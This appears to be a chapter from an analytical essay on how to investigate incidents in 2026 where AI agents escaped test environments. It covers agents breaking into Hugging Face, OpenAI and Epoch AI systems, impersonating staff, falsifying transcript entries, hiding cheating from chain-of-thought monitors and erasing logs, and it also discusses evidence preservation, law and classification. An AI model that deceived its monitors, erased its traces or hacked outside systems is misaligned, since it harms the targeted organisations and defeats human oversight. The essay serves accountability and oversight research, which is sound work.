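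In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, so the written reasoning usually left out something that had affected the answer.

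METR replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the model could easily use those hints without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough to require working through, the model almost always wrote out that reasoning. This is reassuring for a case like Hugging Face, because an agent is unlikely to plan a break-in over several days without writing some of it down, but less so for a single bad click.

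Both studies used models from 2025, and training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to cheat without mentioning it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to omit, shape or hide their reasoning. An investigator should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on the content of its chain of thought. A plan written by the model is strong evidence if another organisation's logs show the same plan being carried out. Innocent-sounding reasoning is much weaker evidence of an innocent motive.

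### Anthropic's espionage report

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, says that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

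Anthropic never claimed that Claude had acted without human instruction. TheBlaze's *Unprecedented AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting sophisticated cyberattack* quotes the company explaining that human operators tricked Claude by pretending to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. The dispute was over how much the AI had done, and Anthropic published very little on this point that anyone could check. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are details such as network addresses and file hashes that other organisations could have looked for in their own logs. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) collected similar doubts.

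The percentage was hard to assess even for readers who trusted Anthropic. A person who makes five decisions while a model runs 1,000 commands has done 0.5% of the actions, but may have made every choice that mattered. Anthropic also corrected its public summary the next day. The summary had said the AI made thousands of requests per second, instead of thousands of requests, often several per second.

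In favor of Anthropic's account, the company admitted in its report that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work. A company inventing a story to advertise its model would probably have left that out. Anthropic also had good reasons not to name victims. The attacks of 2026 make its account look more plausible than it did to critics at the time, though they are not evidence about this campaign. Anthropic could have let an outside examiner count the human messages in a sample of the transcripts and compare a few of the attacks with the victims' logs, without publishing the transcripts or the logs.

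### Moltbook and its human authors

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where AI agents were supposed to post while people watched. Within days, posts about founding a religion and about hostility to humans spread widely, and some readers took them as signs that machines were developing their own aims.

The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to the internet, as Gal Nagli described in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026). It listed 1.5 million registered agents belonging to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one with a simple web request. Until the site fixed the exposed database, strangers could also take over accounts and edit existing posts. A post on Moltbook was therefore poor evidence that an AI had written it.

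In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Many of the agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals. A person who prompts the agent in between makes the gaps between posts less regular. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. Gaps of 240, 235 and 245 minutes give about 0.02, while gaps of 5, 300, 20 and 400 minutes give about 0.95. None of the viral episodes Li traced began with an account that was clearly running by itself. When the site came back after a 44-hour shutdown that had reset the agents' access keys, 87.7% of the accounts that returned early showed signs of human influence.

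The timing method is limited because a person can schedule posts at regular intervals, and an irregular rhythm suggests that somebody intervened but doesn't show what they asked for. The agents' full inputs would have revealed more, but they were on thousands of owners' computers. Even so, Moltbook is a clear example of a false alarm that spread before anyone had checked who was writing the posts.

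### One event seen by Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs

In October 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On 20 October about 40 of the agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns FrontierMath. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch noticed, set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff, and within three hours had received 487 messages and 36,411 requests to an address it had planted as bait. In some messages, the agents impersonated Epoch employees.

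Trajectory found the activity separately while reading its transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning. The tests moved to a local copy of the site, but on 23 October some agents recognised that it was a copy, found the real site's address and returned to it. Epoch agreed to further tests from 26 October in which the agents had internet access, and its site received over 65,000 more requests to the planted address. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says the agents accessed no private data.

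Epoch and Trajectory held different parts of the evidence. Epoch's server could show what arrived and when, including the impersonation, but not what the agents had been told or which model they ran on. Epoch said it had not independently verified Trajectory's statement that they were Gemini agents. Trajectory had the instructions and transcripts. Google, which makes Gemini, would be the natural third source, since its records should show whether Trajectory's account sent those inputs, and only Google could arrange a rerun with the original weights.

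Even with both accounts, it is arguable whether the agents acted "without instruction". Nobody told them to hack a website or impersonate staff, but somebody gave them an impossible task and ordered them to keep going. AISI considered a similar explanation for its own incident and found it incomplete, because some of its agents went straight to a harmful method even when they had instructions for solving the challenge properly. A fair description of the Trajectory case would quote the task in full and let readers decide how much of the agents' behavior the order to persist explains.

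Both organisations voluntarily published their accounts on 13 November. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each was honest because it knew the other would publish. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence for a general rule, and that both organisations could improve their reputations by being open. The arrangement would also fail whenever the target noticed nothing, as happened with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models reached.

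### METR's proposal for investigations

In July 2026, before its researchers went into OpenAI, METR proposed that AI companies systematically track such incidents and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

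The review that OpenAI allowed in August was much narrower. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR itself explicitly distinguished answering a set list of questions from a full root-cause investigation. With access to the models, investigators could do the altered reruns described above and find out which instruction, if any, made the difference.

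Training records matter because a company can encourage behaviour that no one orders. Cable and colleagues saw agents progress from simple lookups in November 2025 to clever workarounds in March 2026 and attempted hacking by May. They thought this was consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but could not prove it from outside OpenAI. The company's training records could show whether agents received higher scores when they broke into websites. If so, OpenAI would bear much of the responsibility for what its agents did, even if the transcripts contained no instruction to hack.

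## Claims that an AI erased its own traces

Every method described so far depends on records that survived. Someone who believes that an AI escaped can object that the AI would have deleted them. The strongest version of this objection is that a system able to break out of its developer's network could also edit the developer's logs, and would have good reason to, because a developer that noticed the escape would try to stop it. If so, a successful escape would leave a clean log, and investigators could not treat one as evidence that no escape happened.

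Whether that conclusion follows depends on who held the records and how many of them the system could reach.

### What a clean log does to a belief

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let p be the probability of an escape before anyone looks (the prior), and let t be the chance that investigators would find no trace if the escape had happened. If they would certainly find no trace of an escape that never happened, then:

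```
belief after finding no trace = (p × t) / (p × t + (1 − p))
```

Suppose the prior is 5%, so that 50 of 1,000 equally credible claims are true. If half of all escapes leave no trace, searches will find nothing for 25 of the true claims and all 950 false ones, so a claim with no trace has about a 2.6% chance (25 in 975) of being true. If only one escape in fifty leaves no trace, that chance falls to 1 in 951, or about 0.1%.

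| Share of escapes that would leave no trace | Belief after a search finds nothing | Records that might produce this case |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | One log, on a machine the AI controlled |
| Half | 2.6% | A second log that the AI had some chance of reaching |
| One in fifty | 0.1% | Several logs in different hands, with hashes already outside the company |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true prior for such a claim. Which row applies depends on the records kept before the accusation, and neither side can improve them afterward.

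The objection is correct in the first row, but even there it doesn't support the claim. Someone who thought an escape 5% likely before the search should still think it 5% likely afterwards. In 1942 Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, went further and treated the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans as a sign that sabotage was coming. Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued, in an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that a secret network might well delay its sabotage, but an absence of sabotage is even more likely if no network exists.

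Real logs contain crashes, resets and odd entries that investigators may mistake for traces of an escape, so a clean log can sometimes raise suspicion. If 30% of logs from systems with no escape contain such entries, and an escaped AI always leaves a clean log, then a clean log raises the probability of an escape from 5% to about 7%. A claimant who argues this way needs evidence of how often the company's logs contain such entries.

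The value of t also depends on how thoroughly anyone searched. The economics site Econlib gives an example: not noticing a friend in a room is some evidence that he isn't there. That evidence is stronger in a kitchen than in a crowded stadium. If 90% of escapes leave a trace somewhere, but a company searches only the easiest-to-read tenth of its records, it has about a 9% chance of finding the trace. Its announcement that it "found no evidence" should then lower a 5% belief that an escape happened only to about 4.6%.

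### Erasure attempts in 2026

OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes earlier versions of the model "covering [their] tracks" after breaking rules, in under 0.001% of interactions (fewer than 10 in a million) during internal testing. A developer that runs many millions of interactions therefore cannot dismiss the possibility that a model erased its traces.

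These reports cannot establish how often erasure succeeds, because a developer can count only the attempts it notices. Wijk and colleagues met this problem in the Hugging Face case. Some agents tried to trigger a kind of deletion that would also have removed the evidence that it had happened, so the investigators might have missed a successful attempt. The investigators were still fairly confident that none had succeeded by 13 July, because the agents had tried hard and had a long history of visible failures. They could not rule out a success after that date, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems.

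If a system visibly fails at something many times, that is a reason to doubt that it also succeeded unseen. This reasoning is weaker for a more capable model, which might have fewer visible failures.

Altering a record can leave its own traces. The agents that falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts had to take preparatory steps, which appeared in the transcripts. By 13 July the agents had found no way to remove earlier entries. Some deleted files they could reach while recognising that these were not the authoritative record. Erasing every trace requires finding every copy, including any the system has no information about.

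### Theories that survive every test

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. Nothing an investigator could find in a log would refute the claim that "the AI escaped and erased every trace", but that alone may not be enough reason to dismiss it.

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, argues against rejecting a claim just because the available evidence couldn't refute it. Popper's falsifiability test suits physics because particles don't try to mislead physicists. Keeley asks readers to imagine neutrinos that "actively sought to avoid detection". Investigators of Watergate and Iran–Contra faced people who were hiding evidence, and might have given up too early if they had insisted on theories that the available evidence could refute. The same reasoning applies to an AI that can alter its own transcript.

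Keeley thinks some conspiracy theories are unreasonable because of how much distrust they require as time passes and no positive evidence appears. He discusses a theory that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, a US law-enforcement agency, knew of the plot behind the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing and covered up its failure to stop it. At first the theory involves only some agents and their superiors. The FBI then investigates and reports no such cover-up, so the theory has to include the FBI, and when journalists find nothing either, it has to include them too.

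An erasure claim can grow to accommodate each new piece of contrary evidence. If the developer's log is clean, the claimant concludes that the AI edited it. If the log matches the hashes held by outside witnesses, the AI must also have broken into the witnesses. If the company it supposedly attacked has no record of a visit, the AI must have deleted that record too. Each addition makes the claim fit the evidence but lowers its prior probability. Suppose an escape has a prior of 5%, and an escaped AI would have a 1% chance of also defeating enough witnesses to hide a change. The whole story then has a prior of 0.05%. A clean log doesn't raise that figure much, because a clean log is also expected if no escape happened, so the probability stays at about 0.05%.

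Keeley's argument needs some adjustment for an AI. He relies partly on people's tendency to talk, because it is implausible that nobody in the agency would confess out of guilt or self-interest, if only to a relative. An AI acting alone needs no human accomplices. Anyone who believes an erasure claim must therefore distrust mostly machines, which feel no guilt, and the main obstacle to erasure is the number of separate systems the AI would have to break into.

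Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which Keeley cites, that conspiracies occur but rarely turn out as the conspirators planned. The AI in the story would need a plan that worked on every log, on the first attempt, without alerting anyone watching.

#### Leftover facts

Claims of this kind often start from what Keeley calls "errant data", facts that the accepted account fails to explain or that contradict it. The July case has several. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's times for some of the same steps differ by hours, and OpenAI does not identify who deleted computing resources that its agents had created on 19 July. A story in which the agents covered their tracks is attractive because it could explain both facts as well as everything in the official account.

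Keeley replies that even the best theory should not fit all the data, because some of the data are wrong. For example, clocks fall out of sync and people write incomplete reports. An unexplained fact is a reason to investigate further, and sometimes this leads to a discovery. Hugging Face found an unfamiliar hostname in its investigation, and it turned out to belong to OpenAI. But a collection of unexplained facts does not amount to a rival account until somebody finds evidence that favours one.

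#### Judging case by case

*Treating Conspiracy Theories Seriously* (Dentith, 2016) rejects any general case against believing conspiracy theories and says that people should judge each on its own evidence. Philosophers call this view particularism. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) criticise it but concede that most philosophers now accept it.

Dentith counts Keeley as a fellow particularist, so the two disagree less than it might seem. Keeley also thinks that no definition separates good conspiracy theories from bad ones, but he offers spreading distrust as a general warning sign. A strict particularist could object that distrust sometimes ought to spread, because several institutions may have failed. Dentith (2023), in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, reduces the disagreement by accepting that general criticisms can serve as guidelines for appraising particular theories.

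Dentith (2016) also argues that it isn't clear that conspiracy theories have a low prior probability. An official who gives every erasure claim a prior of one in a million because it sounds like a film plot has decided the matter before looking at any records. After the incidents of 2026, such a low prior would be hard to defend for a claim that an agent reached outside its sandbox, though it might be easier to defend for a claim that an AI copied its own weights to another continent.

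The particularist is right that the records in erasure cases vary too much for one verdict to cover every claim. Keeley's warning sign is more useful later, when an official has to decide whether to keep paying for a search that has found nothing.

### What makes an erasure claim testable

Suppose a critic claims that a company's model reached an outside server between 02:00 and 04:00 on 12 March and then deleted the evidence. Investigators can test this claim if four conditions hold.

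As with a claimed theft of weights, the claimant has to name the system and the hours involved. Here the claim covers 120 minutes of one model's activity.

Outsiders can detect that log entries were erased only if they already hold commitments to the log, such as hashes. If the company sent witnesses a hash of its log every minute, the AI could hide an event only by removing its entry before the next hash was sent or by preventing the logger from recording it. A mismatch between the log and an earlier hash would not show whether the AI or a person had changed the log.

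Logs need numbered entries and regular "still running" signals so that gaps are visible, and investigators need to know how often harmless gaps occur. Suppose 60% of erasures would leave a gap, and 20% of ordinary two-hour periods contain one because of crashes. If investigators initially put the probability of erasure at 5%, finding a gap would raise it to about 14%, and finding none would lower it to about 2.6%. A company can make this calculation possible by publishing its normal rate of gaps before any accusation. If it publishes the rate only afterwards, critics can suspect that it chose a convenient figure.

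Counterparties need their own logs. The owner of an outside server that the AI visited may have a record of the visit, which the AI could remove only by breaking into that server too. Suppose an escape would leave traces in three separate logs, and the AI has a 50% chance of cleaning each. If cleaning one log doesn't help it clean the others, it has a one-in-eight chance of cleaning all three, and a search that finds nothing lowers the belief that it escaped from 5% to about 0.7%. But if one stolen administrator password opens all three, its chance of cleaning them all is still 50%, and the belief falls only to 2.6%. Three copies on one company's network may therefore be little better as evidence than one.

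Both sides should say before the search what result would change their minds. Napolitano thinks that whether a belief is a conspiracy theory depends on the believer's attitude, not on any feature of the theory. On that view, one person can be unreasonable in making an erasure claim that another person makes reasonably. A critic who promises to withdraw the claim if all 120 hashes match and the server's owner finds no visit has made a claim that evidence could refute. A company should do the same, since it can also protect a denial from all evidence, for example by calling every outside log a forgery.

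If the conditions don't hold, the verdict should be Zhao's "undecidable", and the estimated probability of the claim should change little. A government may still have to act. A 5% chance that a dangerous system is loose would justify replacing passwords and asking likely targets to preserve their logs, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that a system has escaped.

### When the company is accused of wiping the logs

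A critic may instead claim that the company deleted the records to hide an escape. The same formula applies, with t as the chance that a cover-up by the company would leave no trace.

For records that only the company holds, t can be close to 1, because the company doesn't need to break into its own log store and can shorten how long it keeps data. A clean log from the company is therefore very weak evidence in its favour, and commitments and counterparty records matter even more than they do for a claim about an AI.

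A company, however, needs people to carry out a cover-up, so Keeley's point about leaks applies in full. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) adds that a lack of leaks counts against a theory when people have looked for leaks and found none, and that more ambitious conspiracies are less likely to stay secret. Two engineers might keep quiet about one deleted file, but it would be much harder to silence everyone who had responded to a serious incident over several weeks.

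A deletion is suspicious only to the extent that an innocent company would have been less likely to make it than a guilty one. After a break-in, companies routinely wipe compromised machines, as OpenAI did in July. If 95% of guilty companies and 90% of innocent ones would do this, learning of the wipe raises a 5% probability of guilt to only about 5.3%. Suppose instead that a company deleted network logs that its own policy required it to keep, and that 40% of guilty companies but only 2% of innocent ones would do that. The probability would then rise from 5% to about 51%. A company can avoid much of this suspicion by copying the disks before it wipes them and giving a hash of the copies to an outsider.

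Distrust of a company can also be specific and reasonable. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms it had set for the investigators and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. OpenAI could satisfy this critic by granting that access. But someone who demanded such an inquiry and then rejected its findings on the grounds that the agency was part of the conspiracy too would fit the pattern Keeley describes.

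A company that has lost or destroyed logs might also tell investigators who ask for them that an AI deleted them. Like any other claimant, it should have to name the agent and the hours and show that the agent could write to the log store. If hashes held by outsiders show that the log was intact an hour after the company shut the agent down, the company has to explain the loss another way.

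## Who holds incident records and who can take or silence them

When a company blames an AI for missing logs, its claim is easier to check if someone outside the company has a copy, but few outsiders do. The developer is usually the custodian of a record, meaning that it holds the record and controls access to it. The developer also decides how long to keep the record, under laws that mostly cover reports rather than the evidence behind them.

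### Custodians after an incident

An AI developer normally holds the transcripts, the weights, the training records and the logs of its own network. Its cloud provider separately records which accounts used which machines and how much data they moved. The developer would find the provider's records harder to edit, but the provider may not be neutral. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Cloud records also expire. Amazon's cloud service keeps its standard event history for 90 days. That history covers administrative actions but not reads of individual stored files, which are logged only if the customer chooses to pay for it.

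The organisations that agents break into have their own server logs, but often don't know that those logs matter. A TechRadar columnist counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026. In about half, the actions affected an outside party. Warnings can come late, as the one to Services Australia did, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. US federal agencies are supposed to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). Logs kept that long would still have been available in both cases.

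Investigators hired after a break-in often work for the company's lawyers, as CrowdStrike did for OpenAI. US law lets a company withhold much of what such experts write for its lawyers to prepare for a lawsuit. The guidance that three federal agencies issued in October does not mention this privilege, and National Law Review advises companies to structure their investigations to keep it. But after a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by the security company Mandiant, partly because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The privilege also covers only the report, not the underlying facts, so a court can still demand the server logs that the investigators read.

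### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". California's law, SB 53, allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. SB 53, whose text appears in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), covers four situations:

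- somebody accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results
- harm results because a "catastrophic risk" has materialised
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

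A catastrophic risk here means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The rule on weights would therefore not apply if a thief copied a company's most advanced model and nobody was hurt.

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported his testimony in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. There were no reported injuries and no sign of damage approaching $1 billion, so only the rule on deception could plausibly have applied. The agents got around OpenAI's network controls and falsified entries in their transcripts during a test of hacking, not deception. OpenAI could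 reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and that none of this demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI, an AI law research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered reporting under any of the three state laws.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted that bill.

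When a company does report an incident, the public may not find out, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act. Officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the largest developers also send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. California could therefore hold a report that contradicts a company's public denial, or one that would reassure the public after a false alarm, and have no duty to publish it.

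### The missing duty to keep evidence

LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, argues that the state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. Under SB 53 alone, a company could file an accurate report on day 15 and delete the transcripts on day 16. The law's one retention rule requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to keep the full text for five years, which preserves statements of policy but not records of what a model did. The Illinois law also requires an annual independent audit of the largest developers, and an auditor may well ask for logs, but by then an incident could be many months old.

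Other US law partly fills the gap. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, and if it deletes electronic records to deprive the other side of them, a judge may tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. These rules apply only once a company has some reason to expect that someone will want the evidence. Anthropic did not know in August that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police, so routinely deleting the transcript that month would probably have been lawful.

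GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve, extend reporting to near misses and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious cases. It also suggests trying out "safe harbor" arrangements that would protect companies making candid, early reports. This would reduce companies' incentive to disclose little, though it would have to avoid protecting the conduct that caused the incident. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains why the gap matters for laws modelled on SB 53, under which the government trusts companies to design their own safeguards while public bodies check their claims. A government that receives a company's summary with no preserved evidence behind it can verify little of what the company says.

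The European Union's AI Act is stricter about logs, but mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logging duties do not yet apply. The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office. A more specific, voluntary code of practice gives these developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights, and asks them to keep their documentation of the incident for five years.

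LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, though its title suggests the Act may not always require this. According to GovAI, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation afterwards. A report in Brussels is still useful in an American dispute because a US official cannot withdraw it.

### Federal guidance and the White House task force

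The guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October comes closest to an American standard for keeping evidence. According to National Law Review, the agencies ask developers to retain "tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs" from which investigators can reconstruct what an agent did, and to keep agents away from those logs. They also advise running agents on single-use machines, which disappear after the run, so developers have to move the logs elsewhere before then. The agencies want developers both to preserve a compromised environment and to rebuild it, but a developer that rebuilds before copying the disks will destroy evidence.

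Two of the practices would have improved the investigation of the July attack. The agencies recommend cross-checking findings with AI models from outside the family under investigation, but the outside investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse its own behaviour. The agencies also recommend notifying every party whose systems an agent exploited, including those that were not the final target, and sharing timelines and transcripts with their security staff. If developers did this promptly, each victim would also hold a copy of part of the developer's record.

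These practices are all voluntary, and developers need to preserve material such as weights only "to the extent necessary" for an investigation, so they decide how much to keep. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, so ignoring them could prove expensive in court. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering updating its log management guidance to cover forensic evidence.

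The White House has its own reporting process. Hoefer recounts that in October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. But the White House's account of the first meeting, quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, mentions no new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that failed to disclose an incident. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the task force, told CNBC that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

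Emil Michael, the Defense Department's head of technology, is designing the system developers will use to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". The White House set up its AI task force for only 120 days, a term that would end in mid-February 2027. At the task force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, and members discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that a law protecting companies that share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

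A fast reporting channel to the US government would help officials warn other potential victims, but it would also give incident reports to an intelligence chief and a defence official, whose institutions routinely classify information. A developer that wants its account to remain checkable should publish a cryptographic commitment to the underlying records before sending them.

### The terms for outside assessors

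In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside experts work inside their companies. These "embedded evaluators" could notice incidents that a company had missed or kept quiet. However, the companies largely set the terms that determine how much the evaluators can see.

OpenAI announced four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's, but Mother Jones found that the terms were narrower. Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo can interview and may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.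 Goodfire was promised "deep access", but no definition of the term has been published. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but most of its criticism is based on the announcements.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and says Accenture will have access comparable to an employee's. But Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies have had a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody doing this work should have other significant business with the company under review. METR took no payment for a recent evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

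Some of these restrictions are reasonable, because unreleased models are valuable and a visitor's laptop could be stolen. But an assessor who reads a transcript at OpenAI's offices and leaves without a copy can only testify to what it contained. If OpenAI later denied the assessor's account, outsiders would have to decide whom to believe. Letting assessors take away hashes of everything they read would reveal almost nothing confidential, and a court that later obtained a transcript could check whether it matched the one the assessor had read.

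### Subpoenas, gag orders and warrants

The US government has several ways to get a developer's records. A federal grand jury can subpoena documents without first showing probable cause that anyone committed a crime. Agencies such as the FTC, which opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers in 2026, have similar powers. A company can ask a judge to narrow or cancel a subpoena. It can usually also tell the public that it received one, because grand jury secrecy rules bind jurors and prosecutors but not witnesses.

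Prosecutors can avoid that publicity by going to the developer's cloud provider. A judge may forbid the provider to tell anyone, including the customer, if notice would risk the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardise an investigation. Microsoft said in a 2016 lawsuit that it had received 2,576 such orders in 18 months, 1,752 of which had no end date. In 2017 the Justice Department responded with a policy of usually limiting them to one year. A secrecy order conceals the demand for data but does not normally stop the developer from publishing its own copy of the log, although a developer that doesn't know about the investigation has less reason to do so.

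To get a search warrant, investigators must persuade a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. They can then arrive without warning. They often copy digital records, which leaves the company able to defend itself, but they may also take the equipment, as the FBI took the original 2020 ballots from Fulton County, Georgia. The company can ask a court to return its property, but this may take months. If the government announced in the meantime that the seized servers proved an AI had escaped, the company might have no evidence left to dispute the claim.

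Storing the data abroad gives less protection than it may seem to, because protection depends more on who can retrieve the data than on where it is stored. Microsoft resisted a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act of 2018. The act requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

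### A court order to keep OpenAI's chat logs

A government can also force a company to keep records it would rather delete. Without a judge's approval, investigators can require a communications or cloud provider to preserve existing records for 90 days and can renew the demand once. Courts can order much more extensive preservation, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and argued that deleted chats might contain copies of their articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. On 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and most companies that used OpenAI's models through its programming interface, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts ruled out retention. OpenAI objected that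 this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A district judge upheld the order in June, and OpenAI had to keep saving new logs until 26 September.

OpenAI complied for more than four months at the scale of ChatGPT, so a developer would struggle to argue that it cannot keep the far fewer transcripts from its own tests. The privacy objection is also weaker for tests, which involve few customers. However, the order came more than 16 months after the Times sued, and it could not restore chats that OpenAI had already erased. A similar order after a claimed escape might save the next month's logs when those from the relevant week had already been deleted. A law that required retention from the start would avoid this delay.

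### Classification

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the main rules for classifying information in the United States. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. The information must also fall into one of the order's listed categories, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that its release could reasonably cause.

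A developer's private log would not normally meet the ownership or control condition for classification. The Atomic Energy Act restricts certain information about nuclear weapons no matter who produces it, but Congress has passed no equivalent for AI. Once a developer sends a copy of its log to the task force, however, the government controls that copy and may be able to classify it. The developer would still own the original. But a company that does secret work for the Defense Department has signed secrecy agreements, and it may not want to argue with an important customer about what they cover.

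The order forbids officials to classify anything to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment. This would rule out classifying a log simply because it showed that an official had raised a false alarm. But the motive is hard to prove, because an official who wanted to hide an embarrassing transcript could often give a truthful reason for classifying it. A transcript of an agent breaking into a company, for example, may contain working instructions for repeating the attack, and the order allows officials to classify information about the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security.

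The order also gives outsiders no right they can enforce in court. People with authorised access can challenge a classification internally, and anyone can request a declassification review or sue for the record under the Freedom of Information Act. In such lawsuits, judges usually defer to the government's predictions of harm. Requesters are most likely to succeed if they ask for the parts that reveal no technique, such as the times of events, the number of agents involved, or a finding that no model weights were exfiltrated.

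### United States v. Reynolds

The government can also keep evidence out of a lawsuit by invoking the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court set out the privilege's modern form in 1953, in a case about an accident report that nobody outside the government had been able to read.

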